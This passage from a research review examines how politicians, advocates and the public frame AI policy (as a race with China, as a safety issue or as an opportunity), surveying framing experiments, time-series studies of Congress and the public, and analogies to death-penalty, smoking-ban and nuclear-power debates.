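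The choice was sensible for a study of evidence but would be a poor one for a study of public opinion. Counting every comment equally has the opposite drawback, because it gives OpenAI and Google no more weight than any two individuals. The 16 Big Tech submissions make up less than 0.2 percent of those that Carvão and colleagues kept. Neither total measures influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which mass campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules, and a survey in which former environmental regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

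For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and legal sources. The private sector's apparent success with the Action Plan is therefore probably due more to what the administration already wanted, or to contacts outside the comment process, than to the quality of the companies' references.

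### Comparing the counts

These studies cannot be added together, because the categories overlap in different ways.

| Study | Where rivalry appears | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chueri and Törnberg | Under both threat and opportunity | Only where it concerns work |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | A score for focus on China | A score for existential risk |
| NOTUS | Not separated | Among several reasons for being "critical" |
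| Carvão and colleagues | Accelerationists and national security hawks | At least three worldviews |
| Chamber of Progress | China and competitiveness | Discrimination, misinformation and other topics |

The studies agree most about party differences. Right-wing parties in many countries emphasized AI's economic benefits, and American Republicans were more positive about AI and more preoccupied with China than Democrats were. It is unclear how much of the American difference comes from ideology, because Republicans held the White House and both chambers when NOTUS surveyed Congress, and governing parties elsewhere also tend to be more positive about AI.

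Republicans already mentioned China more often than Democrats in the 2023 hearings, when Joe Biden was president, so being in power cannot fully explain the difference. Being in opposition may do more to explain Democrats' criticism of AI. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat who entered the House in 2023, told NOTUS that much of the early bipartisanship had ended. The American speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied span the change of government in January 2025, so researchers could test the effect of being in opposition by following the same House members before and after it.

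The type of speaker matters at least as much as party. In floor speeches about AI and work, members of the US House leaned strongly toward presenting AI as an opportunity, while most people who wrote to the White House complained about copyright. Copyright, creative work and media were also the largest subject within legislators' calls for regulation. A coding scheme with categories only for rivalry, safety and opportunity could record these complaints as general concern about harm and miss one of the most specific demands that either group made.

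Comparisons between countries are the weakest part of the evidence. The only comparison here that covers many parliaments does not measure talk of rivalry separately, and the counts that measure talk of China are all American. We can't yet tell from these figures whether American legislators talk about an AI race more than politicians in other countries do.

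## Experiments on whether AI frames change minds

Counting how often a frame appears shows who uses it but not whether it persuades anyone. Republican politicians talk more about China than Democratic politicians do. Among the public, Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. The politicians may have persuaded the voters, the voters may have pushed the politicians, or both may have acted on an older distrust of China.

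### Why researchers assign frames at random

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages. If the groups are large, people who read a warning about China will, on average, be about the same age, as likely to be Republican and as worried about AI beforehand as people who read something else. Any later difference between the groups that is too big to be due to chance must come from the message.

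Ordinary surveys can't separate a message's effect from the characteristics of the people who encounter it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, contrary to the researchers' expectations, that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. This is a correlation between opinions, and it doesn't show how warnings affect support. In an experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), a warning that an AI arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced Americans' support for military AI spending. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies asked different questions years apart.

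Even a solid effect on opinion may not lead to a law. To do so, it has to last, matter to people when they vote, and reach officials who are willing and able to act. Observational studies such as Schiff's address whether Congress follows the public on AI at all. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 78 percent preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, but five months later there was still no federal law setting such standards.

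### Do extinction stories crowd out nearer harms?

Some critics say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 different people from the online panel Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

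Each participant saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in how dramatic the writing was. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

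The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the P value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a change with a P value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
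| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the seven figures for immediate harm should be negative, but six are positive. The exception, in Study 2, is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, so a real drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Unlike Study 3, Study 2 included Britons and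 had each person rate fewer statements, so a small distraction effect remains possible in some settings.

The effects on existential concern are small too. A rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. Even after reading about extinction, participants still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that it doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A committee has limited time for hearings, so one issue can displace another even if individuals can worry about both.

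### Setting rivalry against danger

The most useful experiment here would randomly show people either a China-race message or a safety message, then ask them about AI regulation, military AI and cooperation with China. Researchers have recently tested parts of this comparison, but apparently not all of it.

GovAI's older study comes closest. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

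- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official;
- the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the Musk message had a clear effect. Agreement that the country should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent among people who saw it. The call to stay ahead of China did little, perhaps because even the comparison group had just read about the race. The Hawking article made the same claim about war as the Musk message but also did little, which suggests that the result depended on the speaker or the wording as well as the frame. Both warnings were about war between states, not AI escaping human control.

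Rivalry has had clearer effects in experiments on autonomous weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, researchers told some of 2,500 American respondents that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This increased support for such weapons whether the countries were rivals or allies, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation, and some people may dislike being left behind. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

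Polls show the same conditional support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but that opinion shifted if they believed another country was working on them. The type of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did.

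A politician can therefore use the rivalry frame to win money for weapons without turning the public against a treaty. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found a similar combination in discussion groups. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

There is less evidence on domestic regulation, and most of it comes from polls in which people choose between two goals. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling effort, concluded earlier that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, though 66 percent of its respondents still preferred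 policies that limit rapid development. These polls suggest that anyone using the rivalry frame to oppose rules would have to persuade a large majority who favor them. They don't show how many people would change their minds after months of hearing about China and little about safety.

Rivalry might also increase support for some restrictions. In Zhang and Zu's pilot experiment, reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Americans were less willing to have the government encourage a technology when a foreign country owned it. The pilot had only 199 participants, too few to settle the question, but it illustrates that "regulation" can mean keeping a rival's AI out as well as limiting one's own.

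### Optimists, pessimists and unsigned petitions

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and the rest read no statement. Everyone could then choose a petition to support and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

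| Change compared with reading no statement, in percentage points | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Mentioned job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +12.1 | +5.5 |

Opinions moved in the expected directions, but action did not follow. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, even though the balanced one made people more likely to want intervention. Across the whole sample, nearly 43 percent said they intended to sign, and about 3 percent did.

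Support for particular policies was harder to predict. All three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education, even though the optimistic one lowered general demand for intervention. The differences were clearest for policies that closely matched a statement's content. The pessimistic statement led to more support for taxing robots than the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 points.

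An experiment on AI and the environment with 2,142 Americans had a similar result for the opportunity frame. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Speakers in parliaments who describe AI as an opportunity likewise usually ask for investment.

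But Battiston and colleagues' statements paired a prediction with a policy response. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. Readers who asked for protection may have been persuaded by the prediction, the promise or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show some people the same prediction without the promise.

### Competing messages and settled views

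The balanced statement, which contained both promises and warnings, increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points, while the average of the optimistic and pessimistic effects is about 2. The difference could be due to chance, but the promises did not cancel out the warnings. This is a partial test of a common objection to framing experiments, that voters rarely hear only one side and opposing messages would cancel out. In a real campaign, the richer or more trusted side could also repeat its message more often.

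Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative included guardrails. An experiment in which people support or oppose a single proposal would miss such a shift.

Another objection is that people who already have a view will ignore the message, and many do have one. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI that high. People who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried about China, and RAND infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes toward the country. If so,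 a speech about Chinese AI may mostly remind people of what they already think.

In two experiments, frames had more effect on people whose initial views were further from the position the frame favoured. Battiston and colleagues found that people who began with positive beliefs about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those with negative beliefs more to the optimistic one. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the EU and the United States to read descriptions of different risks. Descriptions of disinformation and children's online safety influenced conservatives' views of regulation more than those of liberals, who supported regulation more to begin with. These results are encouraging for anyone trying to persuade opponents, but a frame that only repeats what its audience believes may show little effect in an experiment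 and still help a politician rally supporters.

### Messages designed to work

Advocacy groups also run experiments, usually to find the best way to make a case they have already chosen. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys with a total of 7,867 American adults. Participants had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The institute ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, so most participants had little or no experience with chatbots.

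The messages concerned bias, power and human involvement in AI, and none presented AI as a race with China. One described AI results as an "echo" of society's biases. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 percent higher with this message than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 6.5 percent higher with a version that also mentioned the interests of powerful people. Belief that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4.4 and 6.2 percent with two messages about the people who build and use AI.

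The researchers also asked about policies, including audits and a new federal AI department. But the graphs they use to support their recommendations show only changes in understanding, so these surveys are weak evidence that the messages increased support for regulation. The researchers tested 32 messages on five sets of questions. With that many comparisons, about eight results would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no message worked, and the institute describes no correction for this.

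The FrameWorks Institute advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and to say that it isn't conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this moved people away from talk of AI taking over. The institute considers that an improvement because it regards such fears as a misconception. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI would see it as a loss, and a system does not need to be conscious to escape control.

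In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that mobilize them. They argue that extinction warnings have failed to do so, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely, though it is still harder to persuade people to act than to worry.

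Tests like these show how persuasive a carefully chosen message can be. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it applied to them, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. An ordinary speech in Congress has not been tested this way, so it will probably persuade fewer people.

### One message, one sitting

Five headlines or half a minute of reading is very little exposure compared with years of news. Repetition could make the effect larger, or most of the effect could come from the first few exposures. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of humanlike descriptions of AI, included a set of "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session could produce a measurable change at all.

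These experiments also don't show how long an effect lasts. Hoes and Gilardi used new people each time, which was right for checking whether a result would repeat, but it meant they couldn't tell whether anyone still felt more worried a month later. GovAI suggested trying newspaper op-eds, citing research by Alexander Coppock and colleagues on their long-lasting effects on opinion. The effects of messages about AI may last as long, but finding out would require surveying the same people again.

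Researchers were already disputing what a successful frame proves in 2016. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. He took this as a reason to doubt that the public firmly opposed them. Charli Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that researchers can get almost any answer by asking leading questions. Both points are sound. Horowitz's result shows that opinion can move, which is what a forecaster needs to know, but it doesn't show where opinion will settle once people have heard the other side.

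### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Legislators are almost never the subjects of these experiments. The main exception is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether an email contained a story, expert information or only background about the organization (the control), and whether it emphasized technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. They then recorded who clicked on links to further resources and who registered for and attended a webinar.

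Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories increased it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 percent increase would mean about 13 in 100. Offices in more professional legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy, responded more to both.

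*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) reports no detectable difference, regardless of party, in how legislators responded to emails that framed AI around competition and emails that framed it around ethics. If a rivalry frame were the only way to get a legislator's attention, the ethics emails should have done worse.

The experiment measured only attention, though. A legislator who wants to ban facial recognition and one who wants to protect its makers might both click on the same link, as might an aide who never mentions it to a legislator. The emails were also sent before ChatGPT was released. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan but that later developments have put this in doubt, so the same emails might now divide offices by party.

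Research on other subjects offers a better measure, which is legislators' support for actual proposals. Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals and studied their support for those proposals. A similar experiment on AI could give legislators the same facts about a real bill, present either China or safety as the reason to care, and then record who cosponsors the bill and how they vote.

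## Time-series tests of who leads whom

Until researchers run such an experiment, they have to learn what they can from the order in which people speak and act. If members of Congress usually take up a subject a week or two after the public does, the public may be influencing them. Political scientists test for these patterns with methods that economists developed for forecasting. On AI, they have used these methods to study what politicians talk about, but apparently not which laws they pass.

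### Forecasting one series from another

The usual method is vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series at once from their past values. Take two series, the number of posts about AI each week by Congress (C) and by the public (P). With a lag of one week, the equations are:

C(t) = a₁ + b₁₁C(t−1) + b₁₂P(t−1) + e₁(t)

P(t) = a₂ + b₂₁C(t−1) + b₂₂P(t−1) + e₂(t)

Here t is the week, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are the parts of each week's figures that the previous week's figures don't predict. The coefficient b₁₁ measures how much Congress's posting in one week carries over into the next. The most important coefficient here, b₁₂, measures how much the public's posts add to the forecast of Congress's posts a week later, after accounting for how much Congress was already posting.

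Suppose b₁₁ is 0.5 and b₁₂ is 0.0001. A one-week burst of 10,000 extra public posts then predicts one extra post by Congress the following week and half a post the week after. Researchers call this sequence of effects an impulse response.

If the public's past posts improve the forecast of congressional attention, researchers say that public attention "Granger-causes" it, after the economist Clive Granger. The name is misleading because the test shows only whether one helps predict the other. Christmas card sales, for example, help predict Christmas but don't cause it.

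A common cause can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company releases a new chatbot. Enthusiasts post about it that day, while senators' offices wait for a briefing and post the following week. If this happens at every launch, the public's posts will improve the forecast of the senators' posts even if no senator reads them. Researchers can add events such as product launches to the model as another series, but only if they think of them and can date them.

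### Schiff's test on AI frames

Schiff's study, which covers 2017 to 2019, appears to be the only published test of this kind on AI frames. It compared Congress's AI posts with public Twitter posts that used the hashtag #AI and with *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". A text counted toward a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's dictionary.

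| | All AI texts | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 242,804 (5%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 413 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,921 (68%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are high because most long articles contain at least one word from any given list. The innovation list, for example, includes "change", "billion" and "potential". Schiff checked the dictionaries against 1,000 hand-coded posts from the public and 1,000 from Congress, but did not check the newspaper results. For Congress, the competition list identified 79 percent of the posts that used the frame, and 98 percent of the posts it flagged did use it. The frames also overlap. "Threat" is on the ethics list, so a post about the threat from China would count as both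 ethics and competition.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI posts about competition rose from almost none to about a quarter, and the share about ethics rose from almost none to about half. Among the public, the share about ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

Schiff first compared weekly totals for two groups at a time, using a regression with ARIMA errors to account for trends and for the influence of one week on the next. The table shows how much one group's posts rose above their weekly average when the other group's posts rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation.

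| | Congress, when the public posts more | P | The public, when Congress posts more | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | +22.4% | 0.003 | +2.4% | 0.002 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +1.7% | 0.042 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +2.8% | 0.161 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +1.4% | 0.694 |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress in paying attention to AI in general and to innovation. Coverage in the *Times* was also associated with 13 percent more posts by Congress about AI overall and 18 percent more about innovation. No relationship between any two groups was significant for ethics or competition.

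The P values in the two halves of the table are nearly the same because these regressions compare posts from the same week. They mostly measure how closely two series move together, which doesn't depend on which one the researcher treats as the cause. The percentages differ largely because Congress posts so little. The 22 percent is about one and a half extra posts a week, while the 2 percent is 753 extra posts by a public that averages 31,000. Schiff takes the difference between the percentages as a reason to doubt that an outside factor drives both groups, but it is weak evidence against one.

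In a VAR with all three groups and two weekly lags, the public's posts accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the *Times* for another 4 to 5 percent. Congress explained almost none of the variation in the public's attention. The results by frame had the same pattern as before.

Even so, the evidence that the public moved first is thin. Schiff found no significant effects in regressions that used only posts from one, two or three weeks earlier. Tests with the VAR also pointed to influence within the same week rather than from earlier weeks. The impulse responses can't show which group moved first within a week, because calculating them requires the researcher to assume an order. Daily figures might help, but Congress averaged little more than one AI post a day. The study is better evidence that the public, the press and Congress talk about AI at the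 same time than that any of them leads.

Schiff's robustness checks support the pattern across frames. One used the same error model for every pair of groups. Another followed individual members week by week, for 100,323 observations, and found that a rise in posting by the public went with about 1.1 extra AI posts a week across Congress. Among the 42 members who had posted about AI at least ten times, the estimate was 5.5 extra posts. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because both can be right only if the other members posted less. All the checks use the same three years of data, and none accounts for product launches or other outside events. Schiff cautions against reading the results as proof of causation.

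### What 187 posts can show

The competition result is the most relevant to the rivalry frame, but it is based on the least data. Members of Congress wrote 187 posts about competition in three years, or about 1.2 a week, so many weeks must have had none. The weekly average in Schiff's regression results is even lower, at 0.81.

The study detected no public influence on how much Congress talks about competition or ethics, but with so few posts it could easily have missed a real effect. The published figures imply that a typical rise in public talk of competition could accompany anything from a 17 percent fall to a 25 percent rise in congressional talk of it. For ethics, the range is from about a 5 percent fall to about a 30 percent rise. Both ranges include the 20 percent rise that Schiff found for innovation, so the study does not rule out an effect of that size.

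The "public" in Schiff's study consists of people who used the hashtag #AI. Schiff describes them as more interested in AI than most Americans, and as probably younger, more often male and better educated. The sample leaves out voters who worry about AI but never use the hashtag.

Most importantly, the outcome measured is attention rather than law, and a post doesn't commit a member of Congress to anything. In *Looking through a policy window*, a companion study of the federal AI agenda, Schiff found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting attention but only partly successful in shaping policy, which kept its traditional economic and geopolitical goals.

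### Whom Congress follows on other issues

Studying many issues at once gives much firmer results. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared all 651,116 original posts by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 with posts by about 25,000 randomly chosen Americans, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. A topic model identified 46 political issues, including gun violence, Ebola and student debt. The researchers measured each group's daily attention to each issue and used a VAR with seven daily lags. This gave them more than 33,000 observations per group, compared with about 156 weekly observations in Schiff's study.

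Members of Congress followed their own party's supporters most closely. When Democratic supporters devoted an extra ten percentage points of their attention to an issue for one day, Democrats in Congress devoted about three extra points to it in total over the next 15 days. The same change among the random sample predicted an extra two points from Democrats and 1.5 from Republicans. Politicians had less influence on these groups, though they discuss politics far more than most people and so make large shifts in attention more often. News outlets tended to lead both politicians and the public.

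Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out unobserved causes, and that events such as natural disasters can shift every group's attention at once. Their study also doesn't measure framing. Republicans and Democrats used such different words about the 2013 government shutdown that the software found two topics, and Barberá and colleagues merged them. For AI, the result suggests tracking each party's supporters rather than a single national average, but researchers would still have to test whether frames spread the way attention does.

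### When the law comes before the frame

Frames can also change because laws have changed. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, tested this with smoking bans, which spread through the American states over roughly 15 years. They used 52,675 paragraphs published between 1996 and 2013 in 49 newspapers, each in a different state. For each state, they used earlier research on 187 policies to identify the other states whose policies it tends to copy, then counted how many of those states had already adopted bans.

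As more of them did so, the state's newspaper wrote relatively less about the effects on bars and restaurants and more about casinos. The researchers think people were learning from experience, since the losses opponents had predicted for bars did not occur, while several studies found that casinos lost money. Arguments about freedom and health stayed about as common as before, perhaps because they are central to any debate over smoking.

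This study therefore tests whether earlier bans predict frames, whereas forecasting policy would require testing whether frames predict bans. Gilardi and colleagues cite Boushey's 2016 study of criminal justice policies as an example of the latter. AI laws could likewise shape later frames. If a few states pass AI laws and newspapers elsewhere begin to discuss enforcement, a researcher might find that talk of enforcement and AI laws increased together and wrongly conclude that the talk had produced the laws.

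### News coverage and death sentences

The best example of framing that predicts what government institutions do comes from criminal justice. In the late 1990s, American news coverage of the death penalty turned from its morality and constitutionality toward the danger of executing innocent people. *The New York Times* ran 30 articles on capital punishment in 1996 and 235 in 2000, most of them critical. Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun (2007) asked in *The Discovery of Innocence and the Decline of the Death Penalty* whether this change helped reduce the number of death sentences.

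They coded 3,939 *Times* abstracts from 1960 to 2005 for 65 possible arguments and for tone. They then predicted the number of death sentences each year from the previous year's number, net tone (favorable stories minus unfavorable ones), public opinion and homicides. The model also accounted for the Supreme Court's suspension of capital punishment in the 1970s.

A rise of ten in net tone, the number of favorable stories minus unfavorable ones, predicted about 4.5 more death sentences the next year. Each year's total also depended partly on the previous year's, with a coefficient of 0.316, so the long-run effect is 1 / (1 − 0.316), or about 1.46, times the initial one, or 6.6 sentences. Net tone fell from +36 in 1992 to −105 in 2000, which predicts 93 fewer sentences in the long run. The actual number fell from 317 in 1996 to 128 in 2005.

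Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether juries were responding to real exonerations rather than to news about them. Neither the yearly nor the cumulative number of exonerations had a significant effect. Coverage had also changed more than the facts had, since a prisoner exonerated after the innocence frame took hold received on average more than 13 times as many stories as one exonerated before. But in the models that included exonerations, which began in 1973, the effect of tone was significant only at the 10 percent level.

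Other developments could have influenced newspapers and juries separately. *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), the book that grew out of this research, describes a "social cascade" that started with legal clinics and innocence projects. In a review of the book, Shapiro adds that cases of police misconduct and the Illinois governor's decision to halt executions and commute all death sentences also helped the movement.

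Net tone also combines framing with the amount of coverage. If 60 percent of stories are unfavorable and the rest favorable, net tone is −6 with 30 stories and −47 with 235. Some of the effect could therefore come from people hearing more about the death penalty.

Both studies get their power from covering many comparable decisions over a long period. Courts imposed between 42 and 317 death sentences a year for more than four decades, and a death sentence meant much the same thing in 1980 as in 2000. The smoking study covered seven kinds of ban, such as bans in restaurants and private workplaces, across 49 states and 18 years. Congress has no similar record on AI because it has passed few AI laws and they differ greatly.

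### State legislatures as a testing ground

The states are more promising for these tests. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), the number of AI laws enacted by states grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. In September 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported 1,065 state AI bills active that year in a Vanderbilt University database, very few of which had become law.

Recent research on these bills mostly looks at the conditions in which they appear and advance:

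- Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* reports that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states have proposed the most AI legislation.
- *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* follows bills since 2018. In its supplementary analysis, bills advanced less far where inflation and unemployment were higher, and somewhat further where Democrats controlled the state government. Adoption of AI laws in neighboring states made no clear difference.
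- Schiff's work on how AI becomes polarized combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of laws that passed, so it can compare what legislators thought with what they did.
- Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, comes closest to the question of framing. This dissertation examines the institutional, political and rhetorical forces behind AI bills in all 50 states from 2017 to 2025.

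No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether earlier AI frames predict who sponsors a bill, how legislators vote or whether a state enacts a law.

### Designing a proper test

A researcher could start with every AI bill in the 50 states and estimate p, the probability that a bill passes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = state + month + party control + sponsor's party + subject of the bill + earlier frames

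The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California and Wyoming. The month term removes the effects of anything that affects all states at once, such as the release of ChatGPT. Researchers can't use a separate term for each month when studying Congress alone, because they have only one Congress to observe each month. Neither term removes the effects of a temporary local event, such as a deepfake scandal that could prompt both alarmed speeches and a new law in one state.

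The frames should come from speeches and news from before the bill appeared, since sponsors choose words to promote a bill they have already written. The lag should also suit the outcome. Two weeks may be enough for social media posts, but a bill can take months to pass and may have to wait for the next session. Researchers should also test whether new laws change the frames, as the smoking study did.

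A test that records only whether AI bills passed would treat a subsidy for AI companies and a limit on what they may build as the same outcome. Coders should also record what each bill would do, such as restrict developers, exclude foreign systems or pay for research. They shouldn't have seen the speeches, because they might read a bill as a safety measure if its sponsor had talked about danger. Dated committee and floor votes would provide more outcomes than final passage and show which legislators had changed position. Random assignment, which Schiff and Schiff used for their emails to legislators, would address common causes more directly, but nobody can randomly assign a state's entire debate.

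The hardest part of the test is forecasting which bills will pass. With dozens of possible frames, lags and sources, a researcher can almost always find a combination that fits past laws. To avoid this, the researcher would choose the model using earlier sessions, publish a probability for each bill at the start of the next session, and then compare the model's accuracy with that of the same model without frames.

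*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes part of such an exercise. Language models estimated the chance that each of 99 bills would pass, given a summary, the bill's provisions, sometimes a few earlier events, and the historical enactment rate of 14 in 558 bills, or 2.5 percent. Adding the frames from earlier debates would take little extra work, but the test would need bills whose outcomes the models could not already know.

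Accuracy is a poor measure for rare laws, as it is for rare frames, because predicting that every bill will fail would be right 97.5 percent of the time. The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Giving every bill a 2.5 percent chance would score about 0.024, and a model with frames would have to score lower than both that and the best model without frames. A thousand bills would produce only about 25 laws, so distinguishing a modest improvement from luck would probably take several legislative sessions.

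## What earlier technology debates show

It will take years for legislatures to pass enough AI laws for us to test whether framing predicts policy, but older technologies already have long records. Americans argued for decades about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and computer attacks. They also feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in rockets, and later that Japan was overtaking them in computer chips. For each case we can ask how researchers measured the framing, whether it changed before the policy did, and what else could explain the outcome.

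### Nuclear power: a new image and new overseers

In 1989, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published the best-known study of how nuclear power is framed. They sorted television news, newsmagazines, political cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s into "packages", each a frame with its own slogans, images and arguments. The progress package presented nuclear power as a source of growth, while the runaway package presented it as a technology that people had started and could no longer control. Other packages stressed energy independence, poor value for money or the industry's lack of accountability to the public.

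In 1966 part of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit, and journalists paid little attention. Gamson and Modigliani argue that nuclear power was then widely framed only as progress, so reporters had no ready story about a dangerous technology. They had one by 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened. A *Time* cover cited in Big Think's *Going Nuclear* showed the reactor under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". But the accidents also differed, since Three Mile Island remained an emergency for days and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

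Gamson and Modigliani treated news and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other. They did not claim that the news had changed public opinion. News is also an incomplete record of opposition. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, which borrows part of their method, identifies four successive packages in opponents' rhetoric over 34 years and finds that the media did not report all of this rhetoric.

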